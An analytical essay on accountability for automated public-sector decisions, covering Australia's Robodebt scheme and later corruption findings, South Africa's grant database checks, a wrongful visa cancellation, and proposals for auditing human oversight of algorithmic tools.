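
The Department of Human Services, now called Services Australia, had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. It treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and each year it reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, used legal powers to get detailed pay records from the employer. Officers averaged a person's income only in limited circumstances, and often with that person's agreement.

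The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme was a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. According to its overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the department planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, mostly without an officer's involvement. It dropped the file check, the conversation and the request to the employer. Recipients now had to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's own website had told people to keep them for only six months.

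Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online, and told staff to send callers back to the website. In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact. Some did not reply because they had moved house or no longer checked their online account, so the software averaged their income. Others logged in and confirmed that the yearly total was correct, without having been warned that the department would then average it.

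Robodebt thus reversed the accountability relationship Bovens describes. The agency made a claim about a citizen's past, and the citizen had to explain herself to it. The savings depended on this reversal, because checking every case as before would have required many more officers.

### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

Human Services designed and ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and the underlying law. In late 2014 Social Services' own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law. A briefing to the ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the version prepared for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said no legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

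Holmes found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan had really changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which investigates corruption in the federal government, later took a more generous view of several officials. It concluded in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that two designers at Human Services honestly saw no difference in principle between the new averaging and the old, and that two Social Services officials came to agree that no new law was needed. The designers' argument leaves out what officers used to do before resorting to an average. Still, their belief helps explain how the scheme went ahead without everyone involved lying.

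By the end of 2016 the press was reporting on inaccurate debts, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation. The NACC found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. Her department left the 2014 legal advice out of its first reply to him, and suggested in its second that Human Services had since changed how it would use averaging. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law.

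The Administrative Appeals Tribunal was reaching a different conclusion in individual appeals. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of his five rulings against averaged debts. The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate. In another 114 the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the relevant law. Human Services rejected Carney's reasoning and continued to average, but it did not appeal his rulings. An appeal would have put the legal question to a higher body.

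Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted that she had never read a key tribunal ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The tribunal made about 13,000 rulings a year, far too many for one manager to read. Someone had to identify the rulings that cast doubt on thousands of other debts, and the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that both departments have a system for doing so.

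The scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone that November, and in 2020 it cancelled the averaged debts and began repaying the money. It settled a class action for A$112 million on top of the refunds. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence about what officials knew.

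### Who answered for Robodebt

In a sealed chapter of her report, Holmes referred six people to the NACC. The table gives the main points of each referral and the NACC's conclusion.

| Person and post at the time | Royal Commission, 2023 | NACC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager at Human Services | Helped to write a proposal that hid averaging from Cabinet | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services officials |
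| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary at Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official at Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel at Human Services | Dishonestly failed to advise that averaging was unlawful | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading a Cabinet committee; acted to keep the illegality from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
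| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | May have known that the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

In April 2024 the NACC decided to take no action on any of the six referrals. The Inspector of the NACC then found, in *Inspector’s Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission’s decision not to investigate referrals* (2024), that the head of the NACC had mishandled a conflict of interest over one of them, and the report led to a fresh decision. The investigation that followed held 35 days of private hearings. Chaney (2026), in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, criticised the lack of public hearings.

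Withnell and Wilson had already retired, and neither will be prosecuted. The NACC thought it could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt without the admissions they made during its investigation, which a criminal court cannot legally use. A body that can use people's answers only for its own findings may get a fuller explanation but be unable to pass the evidence on to a body that can punish them.

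The NACC cleared Morrison mainly because of how the departments and ministers had divided the work. His portfolio put 51 proposals to the Cabinet committee that year, and the committee's members relied on short summaries by the finance department. The NACC thought a minister could not re-examine a legal question his department had signed off, and it attributed his failure to notice the problem to the departments. That is a reasonable answer to an accusation of dishonesty, but it is less satisfactory as a general account of accountability, because the minister relied on Social Services, which had relied partly on assurances from Human Services that there would be no averaging. No independent lawyer had checked the proposal before it reached the minister.

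The Australian Government, by then led by Morrison's opponents, wrote that ministers of the former government "bear ultimate responsibility". Parliament and voters can hold a minister to that standard without proof of dishonesty, but the NACC could not. It agreed with many of the criticisms of "serious maladministration" but noted that maladministration is not the same as corruption.

A disciplinary inquiry applied yet another standard, the public servants' code of conduct. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that 12 current and former public servants had breached the code 97 times. Campbell accounted for 12 of the breaches, including a failure to ensure that anyone sought legal advice on the scheme. She can have breached the code without being corrupt, because a manager can breach a duty through carelessness rather than dishonesty.

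In March 2026 the attorney-general told parliament that all investigations arising from the Royal Commission had finished. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who lost A$11,500 from her bank account in 2017 despite agreeing to a payment plan, called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising" in Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). Her criticism is fair as far as individual penalties go, but the scheme's officials did eventually have to explain themselves in detail, and the state paid large sums.

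### Refused by a database in South Africa

People who received a Robodebt letter at least knew the agency had made a claim against them. In South Africa, automated checks refused a grant to people who had never received it, and these applicants had to show that the records were wrong.

The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 for people with almost no income and now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that regulations of April 2022 made applications online only and often treated the automated result as final. Software looked for other income in government databases and applicants' bank accounts. Any deposit could count as income, including a loan or money held for someone else. Refused applicants could appeal only online.

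The government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people, but by 2022 only 5.6 million were receiving the grant. Some people never applied and the income limit excluded others, so the gap does not measure the software's errors.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in 2023. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those on online-only applications and on bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the judge, Leonard Twala, thought the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people. He ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit in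 line with living costs and increase the grant over time.

The state appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that the changes could cost up to R139 billion a year, and one judge asked why people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). Three months later, the Supreme Court of Appeal still had not ruled (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people were then receiving the grant, and the government had put its plans for a permanent income support scheme on hold until the judgment.

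The campaigners told the appeal court that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that officials rejected 99% of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Both figures come from one side of the case. But if close to a third of refusals were wrong, a working appeal system would have reversed far more than 1% of contested refusals. An appeal that only repeats the check against the same records will usually give the same answer.

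### The official who would not check

Even a person who has the right document may be unable to get an official to read it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes an Australian visa case. The Department of Home Affairs had refused protection to a man the Ombudsman calls Mr D. He appealed, and one division of the tribunal sent his application back to the department for a new decision. A second division, hearing his wife's case, ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Mr D because the first had already dealt with him.

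Staff entered the second ruling in the department's records but left out the reason. The software treated "no jurisdiction" as meaning that Mr D had never made a valid appeal, and in October 2023 it cancelled the bridging visa that let him stay while he waited. His employer suspended him, and the family lost its only income.

Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, which showed that the cancellation was wrong. The department told Mr D to apply for a new visa, then rejected that application, wrongly claiming that he had no valid protection application open. It rejected a second because nobody had revoked the cancellation. When he complained, officials told him that a decision could not be reviewed once made and that he should stop complaining about it. His third application succeeded, after the family had gone more than two months without income.

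The original mistake was small, and a person could have made it. It became so harmful because officials kept treating the cancellation as a fact about Mr D, even though they had the document that disproved it. The reply about the second application was technically correct, since the cancellation still stood. The Ombudsman found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably. The department accepted all six of his recommendations, which included apologising, telling Mr D how to claim compensation and reviewing why the correction had taken so long.

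### When nobody outside knows that a system exists

Mr D knew that something had gone wrong. A forum can do much less if neither it nor the affected person knows that software is making decisions. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. Four disclosed in the information they must publish that they did so. Outside evidence suggested that two others probably automated decisions too. The reviewers could not tell whether the remaining 17 did.

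Some of those 17 agencies may have the legal power to automate decisions but never use it. An outsider cannot tell them from agencies that use automation and have failed to mention it. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes one regulator in the review that said it did not use AI without human oversight, yet used a program to calculate fees. Both can be true if the program is a simple calculator, which is why the OAIC wants agencies to disclose every type of automated decision, not just AI.

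An agency can also disclose that it uses automation and still leave much unexplained. The health department was one of the four agencies that disclosed their automation, but a year later the Ombudsman found that it had not adequately explained its aged-care tool. A person who learns that a program set her funding still needs to know the rule and the facts it used before she can argue that either was wrong.

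### Appeals and audits

An appeal can get one person's money back, and it can produce a careful ruling on the law, such as Carney's. But it begins only when somebody suspects a mistake and has the time, health and documents to contest it. The Royal Commission counted 545 tribunal cases about averaging, or about one for every 700 people from whom Robodebt took money. Others may have had their debts corrected earlier, in an internal review. As with the reviews of home-care levels, the share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to the share of all decisions that are wrong.

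Michigan's experience gives a rough measure of how many wrong decisions appeals leave uncorrected. The state's unemployment agency looked back over nearly 68,000 fraud findings, of which only 4,955 had already gone through an appeal. Staff reviewed the rest and reversed about 44,000. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about one in ten of the wrong findings.

An auditor can check a random sample of debts without waiting for complaints. If 30% of an agency's debts are wrong, a sample of 400 will usually show an error rate between 25% and 35%, and the agency could do this check before it sends out thousands more letters. But the checkers need better information than the software had. For Robodebt, they would have had to get fortnightly pay records from employers, which the scheme had stopped collecting.

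They also have to test whether the procedure itself is lawful, which the quality checks on Australia's automatic payment cancellations failed to do. The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation examined the Robodebt system as a whole but relied on what the departments chose to tell him. The Royal Commission therefore recommended legally requiring agency heads and their staff to help the Ombudsman, and strengthening his power to obtain information. The prime minister's department told the NACC in February 2026 that the government had made both changes.

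Random audits, unlike appeals, can miss the person who needs a correction. An auditor who examined a few hundred visa cancellations might well have found the fault in how Home Affairs recorded tribunal rulings. But the auditor would probably never have opened Mr D's file, and his family needed an official to read one document in the week his lawyer sent it.

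## Ways to make the division of roles clear

Nobody at Home Affairs seems to have thought it was their job to act on the document Mr D's lawyer sent. An agency can reduce this kind of confusion by writing down, before it starts using a system, who makes each decision and who must act when the system is wrong.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for setting out who does what. An organisation describes the task, the system and the staff who use it, then lists who monitors the results, who can step in and on what grounds. It does this separately for the people who correct single results, the developers who look for patterns and can retrain the model, and the compliance officers who enforce legal duties. When the researchers filled in the template for a hiring system, they noticed that it had two official overseers, each of whom might leave the work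 to the other. It is useful to find such a problem on paper, but the researchers did not test whether organisations that use the template make fewer mistakes.

A written statement can also describe the wrong decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. For example, a statement that an officer decides whether a claim is fraudulent may leave out the flag that stopped the payment a month earlier.

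Staff may also misunderstand the role the agency assigns them. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers asked people to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing the marks. One group eventually decided to look for students whom the system had failed by giving them too few points. A caseworker who has to "oversee" a score needs to be told just as specifically what to look for.

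### The power to override

Where staff cannot change a result, as in Australian home care, stating roles clearly only confirms that they are powerless. The Australian override bill would have let them change it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that job descriptions should include the power to override. It also wants staff to be able to halt the whole system if they suspect a general fault, without risking reprisals.

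Giving caseworkers the formal power to change a result may not be enough. Polish labour clerks could change a jobseeker's profile, but according to EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

When caseworkers must explain in writing why they disagree with a risk score, their reasons help the agency find faults in its model, provided that somebody reads and answers them. But disagreeing then takes more work than agreeing, so a busy caseworker has an incentive to accept the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends asking for reasons whether caseworkers agree or disagree. This removes the imbalance, although staff who must justify every agreement may soon paste in the same sentence each time.

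### Green's case against relying on human oversight

The power to override a result protects people only if staff can tell when the result is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that they usually cannot. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automation, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement.

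According to Green, these policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person supervises them. That condition offers little protection if people cannot supervise the algorithms effectively. He cites experiments in which people followed bad predictions, rejected good ones and were usually wrong about when to depart from the algorithm. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of how an algorithm works did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust its mistakes more.

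In his view, requiring "meaningful" involvement does not solve the problem, because none of the seven policies defines it and its usual components have the same weaknesses. The British regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (ICO, 2026) reports that organisations still implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

Green also argues that these policies do harm by making flawed tools look safe. Agencies want overrides because they doubt a tool's accuracy or because the tool leaves out something important. In either case, he argues, they should improve the tool or stop using it. The policies also shift blame from the leaders and suppliers who chose the tool to the employee who used it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

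Green's evidence on people's ability to oversee algorithms comes largely from laboratories and courts, and he acknowledges that Allegheny screeners corrected many wrong scores. Grimon and Mills's later trial in Colorado also found that teams chose better with a score than without one. His claim that oversight fails is therefore too broad for child-protection screening. But his argument about the burden of proof still holds, because good results in one county do not show that staff elsewhere can supervise a different tool.

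He proposes that agencies justify a high-stakes tool in writing before they use it. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the technology became. For other uses, the agency would assess how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | People, with the algorithm only if research shows that it helps |
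| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People, with the algorithm only if research shows that it helps | People only |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would also have to show that the combination works. It would test the tool in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and plan how to monitor it afterwards. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's justification and decide whether to approve the tool. Green models this review on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval, after a public meeting, to use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal and answer comments on it. Arkansas got this kind of step wrong with its care formula.

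One objection to Green's procedure is that, if a score would prevent injuries, children may be hurt while the agency prepares its case. Green limits the procedure to high-stakes uses and points out that experiments with the public are quick, but laboratory experiments cannot show whether fewer children end up in hospital. The Colorado evidence came from a trial with real families, which his proposal, read strictly, would have blocked until laboratory results were available. An agency could reduce the delay by seeking approval for a limited randomised trial.

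A more serious objection is that Green asks for evidence about the tool but not about the people it would assist. Amsterdam found bias in its caseworkers' selections only because it was testing a model. Green partly answers this by requiring evidence that the algorithm would improve human decisions, and by noting that rejecting a tool need not mean keeping the old process. But when that evidence is missing, he still defaults to human judgement, and his procedure does not require anyone to audit it. Agencies should have to measure both the tool's performance and that of their caseworkers.

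Approval also depends on an honest justification. A Cabinet committee approved Robodebt, but the proposal in front of it did not mention averaging.

### Helping people to disagree

Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, and considers it promising to ask for a preliminary decision before showing the algorithm's suggestion. This gives the agency a record of what the caseworker thought without the score. But experiments have had mixed results, and the Douglas County teams, who worked this way, seldom changed their minds after seeing the score. Showing the score last also wastes some of its value if, as Grimon and Mills suggest, it helps mainly by summarising a family's long history.

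Training is the most common remedy and may be the easiest to overrate. Allegheny's screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they had received little of it, and basic facts about what the score covers would have spared them some guesswork. But Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Simple explanations can even make decisions less accurate. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and they chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation. The EDPS recommends that staff practise on known failures, which at least shows them what a mistake looks like.

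Staff also need enough time to review each file. Amsterdam told its staff not to trust Smart Check too much, but that advice is of little use to someone who has five minutes per file. The EDPS's checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift, which an agency can enforce more easily than a general duty to be careful. Limiting workloads costs money, however, and the agency may have bought the score to save money.

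Even well-trained people with enough time may not correct a result if they think their employer likes it. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reported on an experiment with about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants followed advice from a discriminatory AI system as readily as advice from one programmed to be fair. The Commission reported that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness in interviews, and concluded that they needed guidance on when to override the AI's advice. A welfare fraud team with a savings target faces a similar temptation, although the participants were not welfare caseworkers.

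### How to read an override rate

Monitoring often begins with the share of results that staff override, because software can count it automatically. Regulators interpret this figure in opposite ways. Green notes that European and British guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that the human has no real role, whereas the EDPS says a system that needs frequent intervention is not fit for use. It would be a mistake for a manager to aim for a rate in between to satisfy both.

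In the invented example below, three offices each receive 1,000 results and override 50 of them, or 5%.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the tool | 40 | 300 | 40 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 35 | 35 | 2 |
| Overrides that create an error | 15 | 15 | 48 |
| Errors among the 950 accepted results | 5 | 265 | 38 |
| Errors after human review | 20 | 280 | 86 |

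Office A has a good tool and alert staff, who rarely overrule it because it is rarely wrong. Office B has a bad tool, and its staff miss most of the tool's errors. Office C has a good tool, but its staff overrule it more or less at random, as they might if a manager set a quota for overrides, and this more than doubles the number of errors.

Checking whether overrides were right exposes the problem in Office C but cannot distinguish Office A from Office B, because 70% of overrides were right in both. A and B differ in the results that staff accepted. An auditor who re-examined 100 accepted results chosen at random from each office would expect to find about 28 errors in Office B and at most one or two in Office A. The EDPS suggests sampling decision logs, perhaps 10% of them, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* specifically recommends auditing cases where staff agreed with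 the system.

The auditor needs a way to know which results were wrong. In a benefits office, a second caseworker can often find out by getting pay records, ideally without seeing the score or the first decision. This is rarely possible in child protection. Researchers who study judges face the same problem. *Man and machine* (2026) describes how some use the random assignment of cases to examine whether overrides were justified, since it gives different judges similar defendants. An agency could assign reports to screeners at random for the same purpose.

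The EDPS also suggests planting false results to see whether staff notice them, as long as this doesn't affect real people. Staff who know about such tests may become more alert, or they may look for the test cases and neglect ordinary ones.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Where a model selects cases, the audit should therefore include some cases the model did not flag.

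### Publication and a named official

Publishing the rules lets outsiders look for faults that staff have missed or come to accept. Lawyers discovered the cerebral palsy error in Arkansas's formula only through a lawsuit, and someone might have found it sooner if the formula had been published. OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) explains what Australian organisations must put in their privacy policies if a program makes or informs decisions that significantly affect people. The word "informs" covers scores that an agency describes as advisory.

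The public can learn from a register or privacy policy that a system exists, but a claimant can't learn from it whether the system selected her. These documents can also go out of date or describe the tool too favorably, as Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check does. Most of the evidence that publication improves decisions is indirect and comes from several cases in which secrecy delayed the discovery of errors.

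Someone must also be obliged to respond when an outsider finds a fault. Thompson proposes appointing an overseer in advance, which meets this need, and Green would make agency leaders answer for choosing the tool. No study compares agencies with and without such an overseer. The danger is that the agency appoints someone too junior to stop the system, who then takes the blame for it. The overseer therefore needs the power to decide whether the agency uses the tool, as well as a duty to explain it.

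### An allocation of duties for an invented score

Suppose a housing-benefit agency can review 6,000 claims a year. A score ranks claims by the estimated chance that the payment is wrong. Each month the agency reviews the 400 highest-scoring claims and 100 others chosen at random. Payments continue during a review. The caseworker examines the file and writes down a provisional view before the screen shows her whether the score flagged the claim and, if so, which records led to the flag. The agency could set out everyone's duties on one page.

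| Who | Duty | Must know | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency head | Approves the score and answers for it in public | Legal advice; error rates for flagged and random claims; complaints | The threshold and the number of reviews; may end use of the score |
| Data team | Tests the model and audits accepted flags | How the model works; results for different groups; changes in the source records | The model, with the agency head's written approval; may suspend flags immediately |
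| Vendor | Builds and repairs the software | The agency's legal rules; every known fault | Nothing in live use without the data team's consent; must report faults within two days |
| Supervisor | Assigns files and settles disputed cases | Each caseworker's workload; common errors in the records | A caseworker's decision, with written reasons; may not set a target for overrides |
| Caseworker | Establishes the facts and decides whether the payment is right | The benefit rules; what the score predicts and leaves out; the records behind the flag | The payment, after hearing the claimant; may correct records or close a review without approval |
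| Appeal body | Decides the claimant's appeal afresh | The whole file, including the flag and the rule applied | The decision and any debt; may require the agency head to answer a finding of general error within 30 days |

Suppose an employer's wage report arrives twice and the software doubles a cleaner's income. The caseworker sees two identical entries, closes the review and reports the duplicate. The data team then looks for other claimants with the same error and suspends their flags while the vendor repairs the import. If the caseworker misses the duplicate and demands money back, the appeal body can cancel the debt. The agency head must then find out who else received a false demand. Human Services did not do this when the tribunal ruled against averaged debts.

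The arrangement has drawbacks. Most of the 1,200 people selected at random each year will have done nothing wrong, and caseworkers will take longer if they must record a view before seeing the reasons for a flag. The arrangement could also fail even if everyone follows the rules. A caseworker whose supervisor gives her 40 files a day still has the authority to decide but too little time to use it, and an agency head who has promised savings may be slow to act on bad audit results. The agency could limit both risks by capping daily workloads and sending the audits directly to an outside body.

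### Withdrawing a tool in Oregon

An agency can also remove the score from the decision. Oregon's child-welfare agency introduced its Safety at Screening Tool in December 2018, at first with only 11 trained screeners, according to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief*. Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Report* says the tool took its procedure from Allegheny County's, with a statistical correction meant to counter racial bias. Screeners saw a risk score but could depart from it.

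On May 19, 2022, the agency told staff that it would stop using the tool by the end of June. The Associated Press had reported on racial disparities in Allegheny's tool weeks earlier, according to Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use* (2022). Jake Sunderland, the agency's spokesman, denied any connection. He said the agency had decided in 2021 to replace its screening process, and that the score could not be used in the new method, Structured Decision Making, which uses information specific to each family. Senator Ron Wyden, who had raised concerns about racial bias, welcomed the decision as a sign that the agency was taking them seriously, according to PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*.

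Sunderland's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Allegheny's screeners rate a family's risk and safety by hand and then look at a score, so an agency can use both. It is harder to decide what a screener should do when the ratings and the score conflict, and removing one or the other does solve that problem.

Oregon's replacement, Structured Decision Making, is itself a family of standard assessments, so the state did not return to unaided judgement. Evident Change (2023) customised one of these assessments for Iowa. Screeners still need to know when they may depart from the assessment and who will check whether they were right to do so. Sunderland's reasons for the change did not include any measure of whether the old score had made screening better or worse, so they offer little help to another agency deciding whether to withdraw its own score.
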